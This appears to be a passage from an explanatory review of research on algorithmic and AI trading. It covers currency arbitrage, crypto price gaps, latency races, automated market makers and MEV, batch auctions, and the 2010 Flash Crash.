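In a laboratory experiment, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023, *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*) released public news about an asset during trading and replaced some of the human traders with algorithms that reacted faster. Algorithms that posted quotes raised the total gains from trade, but the whole increase went to the algorithms. Algorithms that accepted others' quotes did not raise the total.

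### Computers and people in the currency market

The New York and Nasdaq studies began when algorithms were already common, but currency trading can be studied from the start of automation. Electronic Broking Services (EBS), the main platform on which banks traded euros, dollars and yen with one another, first allowed computers to trade in 2003 and recorded whether a person or a computer had placed each order. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used these records for three currency pairs up to the end of 2007. By then a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of trading in euro-dollar and dollar-yen, and about 80% in euro-yen.

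Their first measure of efficiency was how often the three exchange rates were inconsistent, which allows a riskless profit called triangular arbitrage. Suppose a trader can buy euros at 1.3001 dollars, sell euros at 143.05 yen and buy dollars at 110.01 yen:

1. The trader buys 1,000,000 euros for $1,300,100.
2. The trader sells the euros for 143,050,000 yen.
3. The trader uses the yen to buy $1,300,336.

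The profit is $236, or about 1.8 basis points. It disappears once the price for selling euros falls to 143.02 yen, and the trader's own sales help push it there. All three trades have to happen almost at once, before any of the quotes changes, so this is a job for a computer. (EBS accepted only whole millions, so a real trade would not fit together quite so neatly.)

Opportunities worth at least one basis point existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time by 2007. The share of time with an opportunity of any size fell from 3% to 1.5%.

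The second measure was the size of the autocorrelation in five-second returns, whether positive or negative. Chaboud and colleagues found that it fell from 0.30 to 0.03 in euro-yen and from 0.14 to 0.04 in dollar-yen, but showed no clear trend in euro-dollar, the most heavily traded pair. Computers may therefore have helped most where trading was thinner. The Nasdaq results suggest the opposite, though even euro-yen was a very active market.

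Timing alone does not show that computers caused these improvements. Computer trading may reduce arbitrage opportunities, but those opportunities also attract computers, so a simple correlation mixes two opposite effects. To separate them, the researchers used the fact that the variance of computers' share of trading doubled between the first and second halves of the period, while the variance of arbitrage opportunities barely changed. If the two effects stayed constant, the change in how computer trading and arbitrage opportunities moved together reveals the size of each effect. That assumption cannot be tested directly, but a simpler test of whether computer trading in one minute predicted fewer opportunities in the next mostly gave the same answer.

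A typical rise in the computers' share removed about 0.2 seconds of arbitrage opportunities per minute, a sizeable effect given that a minute usually contained only one or two such seconds. Computers removed the opportunities mainly by accepting quotes that people had left out of line, so part of the gain in efficiency came at the expense of slower traders. Autocorrelation fell mainly because computers posted quotes that already reflected the latest information. This effect was smaller, at 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points from a level of about 5% late in the period.

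### Whether the computers all did the same thing

If many computers follow similar strategies, they will often want to buy at the same moment and so will seldom trade with one another. Chaboud and colleagues turned this idea into a test. Write HC for the volume in which a human posted the quote and a computer accepted it, CH for the reverse, and HH and CC for trades between two humans or two computers. Then:

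R = (HC ÷ CC) ÷ (HH ÷ CH)

If traders meet at random, R equals 1 however many computers there are. Suppose computers post the quote in 30% of trading volume and accept it in 40%. Random meetings would make HH 42% of volume, HC 28%, CH 18% and CC 12%, so HH/CH and HC/CC would both be 2.33. Now suppose computers tend to trade in the same direction as each other, and CC is only 6%. If computers still post 30% and accept 40%, HC becomes 34%, CH 24% and HH 36%, and R rises to about 3.8.

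The observed R was above 1 in all three currency pairs on more than 95% of days. It was highest in euro-yen, where many computers were probably trying to exploit the same triangular arbitrage opportunities. A high R could also mean that people were acting alike, but the researchers thought this less likely because people still did most of the trading and the early programs used only a few strategies.

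On average, the similarity did no visible harm. When computers acted more alike, arbitrage opportunities disappeared faster, which makes sense if they were all correcting the same error. The similarity had no statistically significant effect on autocorrelation. But the data end in December 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, and Chaboud and colleagues noted that the sample contains no truly turbulent period, so it offers little evidence about what happens when similar programs all try to sell in a panic. The effect also depends on what the programs have in common. Arbitrage programs share a reliable signal of the correct price, whereas traders who share a mistaken forecast would push the price away from it.

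### When price gaps have little to do with speed

Makarov and Schoar (2019), in *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets*, found large gaps in bitcoin's price across 34 exchanges in 19 countries, even though arbitrage between exchanges should be simple. Between December 2017 and February 2018, bitcoin cost up to 40% more in South Korea than in the United States for several days. They estimate that arbitrageurs missed at least $2 billion of profit over those months.

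Moving bitcoin between exchanges takes time, and many exchanges did not allow short sales. An arbitrageur would therefore keep bitcoin and cash on both exchanges, then simultaneously buy on the cheaper one and sell on the more expensive one. Makarov and Schoar estimate that the round trip costs a large trader 0.50% to 0.75%, which is small compared with a 40% price gap. Repeating the trade was harder, because the trader ended up with won in Korea and needed dollars in the US. Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders, could block that transfer.

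Two comparisons support this explanation. Gaps between exchanges in the same country were usually under 1%. Bitcoin's price in other cryptocurrencies, which capital controls do not reach, differed across the same exchanges by about a tenth as much as its price in ordinary money. A faster program would not have closed the Korean gap. Even so, Makarov and Schoar found the gaps between countries surprisingly large, since big institutions should have been able to get around the controls. They concluded that too little capital was available for arbitrage.

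Crépellière, Pelster and Zeisberger (2023), in *Arbitrage in the market for cryptocurrencies*, found that the gaps became much smaller from April 2018 and that traders could barely profit from those that remained. *Arbitrage on Markets for Cryptocurrencies*, which covers 21 exchanges from October 2018 to June 2019, also found that the gaps were a fraction of their earlier size.

Neither finding shows that automation caused the change. Crépellière and colleagues link it to more trading by well-informed investors, some of whom presumably used trading programs. Bitcoin futures, introduced in December 2017, also made it easier for arbitrageurs to hedge the bitcoin they have to hold. The large gaps had opened while bitcoin's price was rising quickly, and the price fell for much of 2018, so the gaps might have narrowed anyway.

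### Whether speed discourages research

Even in the currency market, computers were better at reacting to information than at discovering it. In an earlier version of their currency study, Chaboud and colleagues found that trades started by people explained more of the movement in exchange rates than trades started by computers did, and concluded that people were still the informed traders. If computers depend on people for information, it matters whether automated trading makes research less profitable.

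Suppose a fund spends $200,000 on research and learns that a share is worth 5% more than its price. It buys $10 million worth, for an expected gain of $500,000. If trading costs 1%, or $100,000, the fund makes $200,000. If fast traders recognise the order and buy alongside it, the cost might rise to 3.5%, or $350,000. The fund then loses $50,000 and will not do the research next time. The Canadian data in the previous section fit this account. When a fee reduced high-frequency traders' activity, price impact fell most for the investors with the best trading records.

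Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested the idea on US companies' scheduled announcements. If investors have done a lot of research, the price will have moved most of the way before the company reports its earnings. If they have not, it will jump on the day. The measure, called the price jump ratio, is:

price jump ratio = return around the announcement ÷ return from about a month before until just after it

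Suppose a share rises 10% over the whole period, and 4 percentage points of that come at the announcement. The ratio of the announcement return to the total return is 0.40, so 60% of the news was in the price beforehand. If the jump were 4.6 points, 54% would have been in the price, a tenth less. The ratio is meaningful only when the total return is well away from zero. A share that falls 1.9% before the announcement and then jumps 2% has a total return of about 0.1% and a ratio of about 20.

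Using 54,879 observations, each for one company in one quarter, Weller found that prices before announcements contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading. The loss appeared up to a month before the announcement. This is consistent with the Nasdaq and currency results, which cover periods of seconds, because prices can react faster to each piece of news while containing less of what a patient analyst could have discovered.

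Weller's data, like the New York data, do not label algorithmic trades, so the amount has to be inferred. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018), which uses Weller's definition of algorithmic trading, lists the usual signs: many trades in odd lots (fewer than 100 shares), few trades per order, many cancellations per trade and a small average trade. Causation could also run the other way, since algorithmic traders may prefer shares that few people research. But high-frequency trading began at different dates on exchanges in different countries, and a separate comparison based on those dates also found that prices became less informative about companies' future cash flows after it began. Institutional investors also moved their holdings closer to the market as a whole, as they would if they were doing less research.

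However, *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) cites research suggesting that machine learning makes share prices more informative because it is better at predicting returns and judging which companies will succeed. Automation has also narrowed spreads, which makes research more profitable for an investor who trades in small amounts. The effect on research probably depends on what the programs do. Those that detect other people's informed orders reduce the reward for research, while those that analyse company data are doing research themselves.

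### What AI that reads text could change

Older trading programs mostly work with prices and other numbers. According to Chaboud and colleagues, programs that reacted automatically to news and data releases were still fairly rare in currency trading in 2007. Language models can also use text, including filings from small companies that few people follow.

Automated agents could speed up the response to public news or uncover new information. If a thousand agents read the same press release within two seconds, the price moves sooner, but to the same level it would have reached an hour later without them. If one agent compares ten years of a small supplier's filings with local planning records, it may find something new. The price jump ratio could help distinguish the two effects, because new research would lower it and faster reading of announcements would leave it roughly unchanged.

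There is still little evidence from live markets on which effect is larger. Tests on past data are a poor substitute because the outcome may be in a model's training data, and because they treat prices as fixed. In a real market, the agents' own trades change the prices they predict. Researchers have begun to measure price tracking among language-model traders in simulations, but most of the work on markets with many AI traders concerns reinforcement-learning traders.

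Gufler and colleagues put AI traders that learn into a simulated market based on data for ten US shares. The traders learned to use public signals and improved both price efficiency and liquidity. The gains were smaller than fully rational traders would have achieved, and the shortfall grew with the number of AI traders. Each trader has to experiment to learn, and its experiments add random movements to the price. The others cannot tell these movements from useful signals, so they all learn less well. A trader tested alone on old prices does not have this problem, so its results will look too good. Learning traders that come to collude can also make prices less informative, because they hold back from trading on their information.

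Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, worked out when a trader that learns only from prices can beat people. In their model, each person receives a private but imprecise signal of an asset's value. The AI traders receive no such signal. They try out rules for how much to buy at each price and keep the ones that make money. The price is:

price = constant + a × true value + b × noise

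The noise comes from people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Under the model's conditions, all the AI traders end up with the same rule, the one a rational trader with no private information would use. The researchers call this algorithmic herding, though the traders learn from the same prices rather than copying one another.

The most sophisticated people always beat the AI traders, because they too learn from prices but also have their own signals. Less sophisticated people, who use their own signals correctly but ignore what prices reveal, don't always win. Dou and colleagues give an example in which 60% of traders are people, half of them unsophisticated, and the true value has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of noise trading is above 0.30, even the unsophisticated people beat the AI traders, because prices are too noisy to learn much from. If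 it is below 0.15, the AI traders can win, but only when private signals are moderately precise. When signals are very precise, people do better by relying on them directly, and when they are very vague, too little information gets into prices for anyone to learn from.

Three things limit the AI traders' profits. People have information that the AI traders lack. Sophisticated people trade less aggressively, and so reveal less, because they expect the AI traders to infer their orders from the price. And because the AI traders all use the same rule, they move the price against one another. As their number grows, each one's profit falls towards zero.

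People in the model get their signals for free, so it leaves out a potentially large effect. If research costs money, AI traders that learn from prices could cause the damage Weller describes by taking part of the profit from research. Fewer people would then pay for research, and prices would contain less information for the AI traders to learn. Agents that read company filings could replace some of the lost research. How much they replace depends on how different they are, since ten agents that use the same model to read the same filing may add little more information than one.

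## Races between fast traders, on exchanges and on blockchains

Prices adjust to public news partly because fast traders buy and sell at quotes that are out of date. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. Everyone in the race learns the news at the same moment, so the trader whose message the exchange handles first makes the profit.

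### A race, step by step

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a market maker made the offer at 100.05, and the share is suddenly worth 100.20 because the index future jumped.

1. Five equally fast firms, one of them the market maker, see the jump at the same time.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other four send orders to buy at 100.05.
3. The messages reach the exchange within millionths of a second of one another, and the exchange processes them one at a time.
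4. If the cancellation comes first, all four orders fail. If one of the orders comes first, that firm gains the 15 cents that the market maker loses.

If N firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N. With five firms, it loses four times in five, because only one of the five messages is its own request to cancel its quote.

Investors pay for this through the spread. Suppose each race follows a 10-cent jump, and the market maker makes nine ordinary trades between races, earning a half-spread of h cents on each. A slow market maker, which loses every race, breaks even when:

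9 × h = 10 − h

so h is 1 cent and the spread is 2 cents. At that spread, a fast market maker earns 9 cents from investors and loses 9 cents in four races out of five, which leaves 1.8 cents per race. A firm that only picks off quotes wins 9 cents in one race out of five, which is also 1.8 cents, so neither would gain by switching roles. With ten firms, each would earn 0.9 cents, but the spread would still be 2 cents. More competition divides the prize among more firms without making trading cheaper.

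Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the market's rules, not the firms' behaviour. A firm that falls behind loses every race, so each has to keep buying speed, but when all of them upgrade, their odds of winning return to where they were. They estimated that the race to trade on price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index was worth about $75 million a year. In his slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, Budish describes the total profit as roughly constant despite the spending on speed.

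### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary order book data cannot reveal a race, because the book does not record failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including replies telling traders that an order or cancellation had come too late. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same quote at nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

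The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and in roughly one in five the winner would have lost money by closing the position a second later.

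Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the picking off but supplied only 42% of the quotes that others picked off, so on balance they took money from the rest of the market.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost to investors by dividing race profits by the volume traded outside races, which gave 0.53 basis points. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by about 17%. They estimated total race profits at about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

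The global figure is the least reliable, since it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to every share market in the world. The 17% figure assumes that market makers' other costs would stay the same if the races stopped. The figures for the races' frequency and length are much more reliable. These results are consistent with the evidence that automation narrowed spreads, because losses from races can persist even when market makers lose far less than they did when people typed in quotes by hand. The cost is negligible for a household saving for retirement, but a large fund trades enough for it to matter.

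### How an AMM loses to arbitrageurs

An AMM never tries to cancel. Its price changes only when someone trades with it, so it is out of date whenever the price moves elsewhere. The best-known type holds x units of one asset and y of another, and accepts any trade that keeps their product constant:

x × y = k

price of the first asset = y ÷ x

The assets come from liquidity providers, who deposit both kinds in a common pool and share the trading fees. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $200,000 in digital tokens worth a dollar each. Then k, the product of the two amounts, is 20,000,000 and the quoted price is $2,000. Someone who buys one ether leaves 99 in the pool, so the dollars must rise to 20,000,000 ÷ 99, or $202,020. Before the fee, the buyer pays $2,020, which is 1% above the quoted price because the purchase moves the price. The next quote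 is $2,041.

Suppose instead that the pool is in its original state when ether rises to $2,080.80 on a large exchange. An arbitrageur buys from the pool until the two prices match, at which point the pool holds 98.04 ether and $204,000. The arbitrageur has paid $4,000 for 1.96 ether, an average of $2,040 each, and sells them on the exchange for $4,080. The $80 profit comes from the liquidity providers, whose pool sold the ether at prices between the old one and the new one.

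Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, measure this loss by comparing the pool with a strategy that makes the same trades at the exchange's prices. They call the difference loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR). Their general formula, and the simpler one for a constant-product pool, are:

LVR per day = ½ × σ² × P² × |dx/dP|

LVR per day = (σ² ÷ 8) × V

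Here σ is daily volatility, P is the price, |dx/dP| is how much of the asset the pool sells for each dollar the price rises, and V is the value of the pool. In the example, the price moved about 4% and the pool was worth $400,000, so the second formula gives a loss of 0.04² ÷ 8 × 400,000, or $80. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. At a daily volatility of 5%, the pool loses 3.125 basis points of its value a day, or about 11% a year.

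These losses remain even if the price returns to its old level, although many users call them "impermanent" because the pool then returns to its old holdings. Suppose ether falls back to $2,000. An arbitrageur buys 1.96 ether on the exchange for $3,922 and sells them to the pool for $4,000, gaining another $78. The pool has its original holdings again, while the comparison strategy, which sold ether at the higher exchange price and bought it back at the lower one, is $158 ahead.

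Milionis and colleagues compare an automated market maker (AMM) to a market maker on an exchange that loses every race. An AMM is viable only if fees from other users cover the resulting loss, called loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR). In the ether–dollar pool they studied on Uniswap, a large AMM platform, fees exceeded LVR by about 8% of the pool's value a year between August 2021 and July 2022. The providers still lost money overall because the price of ether fell.

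The LVR formula leaves out the fees that arbitrageurs pay. *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (2023) accounts for them by multiplying LVR by the fraction of time that the gap between the pool's price and the outside market price exceeds the fee. A higher fee therefore reduces the pool's losses to arbitrageurs, but it also drives away the ordinary users whose fees sustain the pool. This trade-off is sharper in newer pools that let providers concentrate their money in a narrow price range, because both trading and LVR per dollar are higher.

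### Buying a place in line

Traders on an exchange get to the front of the queue by being fast, but on Ethereum they can also pay for their place. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and specialist firms called block builders choose which transactions go into each block and in what order. Traders called searchers look for profitable opportunities and pay builders for a good position in the block. Builders then bid to have their block chosen. Profits from choosing, ordering or leaving out transactions are called maximal extractable value (MEV).

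Control over the order also lets a bot profit from a trade that hasn't happened yet. Many transactions wait in public view before they enter a block. Suppose a user is about to buy one ether from the original pool for $2,020. A bot buys one ether first, which raises the user's price to $2,061. After the user buys, the bot sells its ether back to the pool for $2,061. Before fees, the bot gains $41 and the user pays $41 more. This is called a sandwich attack, and it carries little risk when one party controls the order of all three trades. Park (2022) shows that any formula that sets prices from the pool's holdings alone allows such attacks. Users can limit the damage by setting a maximum price or by sending the transaction privately to a builder they trust.

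*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much searchers made from price gaps between AMMs and conventional crypto exchanges. From August 2023 to March 2025, 19 large searchers took $233.8 million in about 7.2 million trades on Ethereum, or roughly $32 a trade before paying builders. Three of them took about three-quarters of the total. The number of active large searchers fell from 23 to 11 over the period, even as daily trades rose about sevenfold.

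Builders take much of the money. Searchers that work with a single builder keep less of what they make, and some appear to run at a loss, presumably because their trades help their partner win blocks. Wu and colleagues found that two of the three leading builders had searchers of their own. A rival can't easily break into such an arrangement with a slightly faster program.

The total is an estimate because the blockchain records only one half of each trade. The researchers inferred the other half from prices on the exchange Binance in the seconds around each block. The total excludes sandwich attacks. *An AMM minimizing user-level extractable value and loss-versus-rebalancing* (2023) gives an older and broader figure of more than $600 million for MEV taken from AMM users on Ethereum. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of profit, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem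 has grown or shrunk.

### Slowing the race down

The simplest remedy for exchanges is a speed bump, a short delay that the exchange adds to incoming messages. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). An equal delay for everyone does not change who arrives first, so it cannot help a market maker that has to send its own cancellation. It does protect orders that the exchange itself reprices using other markets' quotes, because the delay does not apply to those price updates.

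Other designs delay only the orders that accept a quote, which gives market makers time to cancel. Critics object that this makes displayed quotes less dependable, because a market maker can cancel a quote while an investor's order to accept it is delayed. Aquilina and colleagues list speed-bump proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019, and note that regulators had reached no broad agreement on what to do about the races.

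Some currency platforms add a random delay instead. If each message waits for a random time between zero and D, a trader who is ahead of one rival by a time d wins with probability:

1 − ½ × (1 − d/D)²

With a lead of 10 microseconds and random delays of up to a millisecond, the faster trader wins about 51% of the time instead of always. That makes a tiny speed advantage nearly worthless. But a market maker with four rivals still has only about one chance in five of cancelling its quote in time, so it has little reason to narrow its spread. A firm could also improve its odds by sending the same order several times, unless the platform prevents it. The effect of either kind of delay on spreads across a whole market is less clear than its effect on the race itself.

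### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the opening example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the four buyers would have to outbid one another and would push the price towards 100.20, so none could buy at 100.05 just by arriving first. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it.

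In the largest real test, which ran in the opposite direction, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared its 100 largest shares with similar shares in South Korea, which had no such change. The table gives their estimates of the switch's effects.

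| Measure | Change after the switch to continuous trading |
|---|---|
| Price impact (losses to better-informed or faster traders) | +36.4% |
| Realised spread (market makers' revenue) | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | +13.3% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | −3.4% (weak evidence) |

Trading volume also rose, probably in part because picking off quotes creates trades. The increase in price impact is about 27% of its new level, close to the 31% that the London researchers attributed to races. Total trading costs rose much less than the London estimate suggests, because market makers' other costs or profits fell. Continuous trading may have made it easier for them to get rid of unwanted positions. In the least active third of the shares, the fall in these other costs or profits cancelled out the rise in price impact.

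The switch came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so Indriawan and colleagues excluded February to April from their main estimates. They must still assume that the pandemic affected trading in Taiwan and South Korea in much the same way, which is plausible but hard to verify.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same event, reporting that depth more than doubled and spreads fell. The company is a large market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading. A later study by Lee and colleagues, which Aldridge (2026) discusses in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, also favours continuous trading for small and medium-sized companies. Liquidity and price efficiency improved for those companies' shares, but faster traders captured more of the gain and individual investors in smaller shares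 lost more. The effect on efficiency was marginal for the largest companies.

These results can be reconciled, because batching can help most in heavily traded shares, where races are most common. Thinly traded shares have fewer races to prevent, and the wait between auctions is a bigger nuisance. But Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the interval that Budish and colleagues suggested, so the switch is weak evidence of how much harm a wait of a tenth of a second would do.

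Critics of batch auctions mainly object that no trade, and so no new price, can occur between auctions. News seldom arrives on schedule, and traders who need to deal at once must wait. For these reasons, Aldridge ranks batch auctions below both ordinary exchanges and dark pools (venues that hide their orders), using a simulation in which urgent traders wait half the interval on average. Aldridge is affiliated with a company that is developing a dark pool. How much the delay matters depends heavily on the length of the interval. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, found that running an existing stream of orders through one-second auctions produced nearly the same trades and prices. That test held the orders fixed, but traders would presumably change theirs if the rules changed.

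Exchanges also have a reason to resist batch auctions, since they earn fees on volume and Taiwan's switch to continuous trading raised it. Several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these are a poor test of the idea because they mostly take their prices from the continuous market. An ESMA review found that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders in these auctions to prices set elsewhere.

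Batching fits AMMs better, because blockchains already process transactions in blocks. At present each trade in a block gets its own price, so the order of trades matters. *Arbitrageurs' profits, LVR, and sandwich attacks* (Canidio and Fritsch, 2023) proposes executing all trades in a batch at the same price, the one the pool quotes after the batch. In the earlier example, the arbitrageur would pay the pool $2,080.80 for each ether, the same as on the exchange, and the $80 would stay with the liquidity providers. A bot could not sandwich a user either, because its purchase, its sale and the user's trade would all execute at the same price.

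In Canidio and Fritsch's simulations, most pools would have earned their providers slightly more than Uniswap's third version did. Ordinary pools already recover much of their loss through fees, which helps explain the modest gain. The method relies on arbitrageurs competing within the batch, so someone who can keep rivals' trades out could still profit. *Uniform-Price Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers* (2026) loosens the pricing rule so that a batch can match more buyers with sellers, requiring only that the product x × y never falls.

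### Which races AI agents could enter

A language model that takes one second to respond is about 100,000 times too slow for a London race decided by 10 microseconds. It would probably also lose on Ethereum, even though the 12 seconds between blocks would give it time to read a price, reason about it and send a transaction. A searcher wants the latest possible price before committing, and a simple program can calculate the right trade from that price almost instantly, while reasoning in text would add delay without adding information.

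Agents have a better chance with news that takes time to understand, such as court rulings and long filings, which conventional programs handle badly. If agents work out what a ruling means in five seconds and people take five minutes, quotes that people have left in the book are exposed for almost the whole five minutes. Market makers would have to use agents too, cancel their quotes whenever a long document appears, or quote wider spreads. This would be the same kind of race at a slower pace, and batching orders every tenth of a second would not stop it, because the differences in reaction time would be far longer than the interval.

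Agents can also write fast programs that race for them, so the model's speed matters only when it revises the code. The model could search for pairs of assets whose prices move together, test a strategy on past data and rewrite the slowest parts of the program. But winning races takes more than software. The leading firms also pay for microwave links, specialised hardware and space beside the exchange's computers, and the leading Ethereum searchers have arrangements with builders. Cheaper software development would help newcomers most on smaller blockchains and newer crypto exchanges, where these barriers are probably lower.

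Even there, ordinary traders might gain little. In the simple model of a race, the spread is 2 cents whether five firms compete or ten, so many agent-written programs would share the same total profit, with less for each. AMMs differ slightly because searchers who compete harder pay more to builders, but that money does not go back to the liquidity providers.

Most agents will probably encounter these races as customers. Aldridge notes that new payment systems for agents settle on blockchains, which exposes the agents to any MEV there. An agent that swaps tokens publicly with a loose price limit is as easy to sandwich as a person. It can protect itself as a person would, by setting a tight limit or sending the trade privately, if its developer or its own reasoning accounts for the risk.

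## Volatility and the withdrawal of liquidity in flash crashes

Fast traders make prices move sooner after news. Studies of ordinary trading days disagree on whether they also make prices move more.

Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) used Nasdaq order messages from October 2007 and June 2008. The messages did not identify traders, so the researchers inferred which ones came from the same program. If an order to buy 100 shares was cancelled and a new order for 100 appeared on the same side within a tenth of a second, they assumed that one program was moving its order as the price changed. They linked such messages into chains called strategic runs, using a method explained in their *Strategic Runs FAQ*. When more long runs were active, spreads were narrower, more shares were on display and short-term volatility was lower. Because volatility can itself attract or deter fast traders, they estimated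 the effect only from changes in fast trading that a share had in common with unrelated shares. The result held in June 2008, when share prices were falling, but neither month contained a flash crash.

In *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2020) studied 42 stock markets from 2001 to 2011. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they used the introduction of co-location, which attracts more algorithmic trading. They found that algorithmic trading improved liquidity, made prices more efficient and reduced implementation shortfall, but raised short-term volatility.

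Higher measured volatility can be harmless. If news makes a share worth 1% more and the price adjusts in ten steps of 0.1%, realised volatility is √(10 × 0.1²), or 0.32%. If the price adjusts in a single step, realised volatility is 1%, even though the price reaches the same level sooner. In an earlier draft, *International Evidence on Algorithmic Trading* (2015), Boehmer and colleagues concluded that neither faster price discovery nor the tendency of some algorithms to enter already volatile markets explained the increase in volatility they found.

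The co-location dates are a weakness in this design. *Supplemental Materials for Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* lists April 2008 for France and Belgium, June 2008 for Denmark and Finland, and November 2008 for Australia, Canada and Japan. Volatility rose sharply in that year's financial crisis. Comparing countries removes only the turmoil they all shared, and the crisis did not hit every market equally.

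The two results can both be right because they concern different kinds of trading. Strategic runs mostly capture programs that keep replacing their own quotes, as market makers do. Boehmer and colleagues' study covers all kinds of algorithms, including those that accept other traders' quotes, and includes many markets smaller than Nasdaq. Boehmer, Li and Saar found that most shares were less volatile over short intervals when high-frequency firms' strategies were more correlated, and that market making explained at least part of this.

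Volatility can also rise while trading gets cheaper. Rzayev, Ibikunle and Steffen found in *Fast and furious* that faster connections between exchanges in Frankfurt and London increased both liquidity and volatility. This could happen if market makers narrow the spread but quote fewer shares at each price. If the order book has bids for 1,000 shares at each cent, a sale of 2,000 shares uses up two price levels. If market makers cut each bid to 400 shares, the same sale uses up five levels, even though the narrower spread makes a sale of 100 shares cheaper.

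### How automated quotes disappear

Most high-frequency firms have no duty to keep quoting, and their programs contain rules that make them stop. The most basic rule limits a firm's inventory, the position it holds. Suppose ten firms will each hold at most 300 futures contracts. Together they can absorb 3,000 contracts from investors who want to sell. After that, they can buy more only if someone outside the group buys from them. Otherwise, they can only pass contracts to one another.

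A loss limit makes a program stop trading once it has lost a set amount, and often makes it close its positions. In a falling market, a firm that has been buying then has to sell. Other rules check the data. A sudden 10% drop in a share's price may be real or may come from a faulty price feed, and a program that trades on false prices can lose a great deal in seconds. Many programs therefore shut down after a large price move and wait for a person to investigate.

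Traders may hesitate to buy during a flash crash because the exchange may later cancel some trades if prices have moved wildly. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 in the crash and sells them at $30 during the recovery. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own and may have to buy them back at $40.

Rules that make a trading firm stop quoting in stressful conditions protect that firm, but they can leave the market without quotes if every firm's rules respond to the same event. Suppose each of ten firms stops quoting on 5% of stressful days. The chance that all ten stop on a given stressful day is 5% if they share one trigger, but about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) if their reasons are unrelated.

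The firms' triggers don't need to be identical for one withdrawal to set off another. Suppose each of the ten firms bids for 100 contracts at every price level, so a sale of 3,000 contracts lowers the price by three levels. If that fall makes five firms stop bidding, the next 3,000 contracts lower the price by six levels, which may be enough to stop the rest.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The best-documented case is the US Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, and the SEC gave the official account in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Times below are New York time.

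| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 pm | Worries about Greek government debt had pushed share prices down about 2.5%. The value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell about 3%. |
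| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases were only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many market makers withdrew from individual shares, some of which traded at a cent. |
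| About 3:00 | Most shares had returned to normal prices. |

The fund company used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, which is the rule Q = η × V from the first section. The rule relies on high volume meaning that there are plenty of buyers, but trades between high-frequency firms also count as volume. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm's target for the next is 4,500. If the firms then trade contracts among themselves so quickly that volume doubles, the target rises to 9,000, even though no new investors have arrived to buy them. The same company had earlier sold a similar amount using manual trading and several algorithms that also took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

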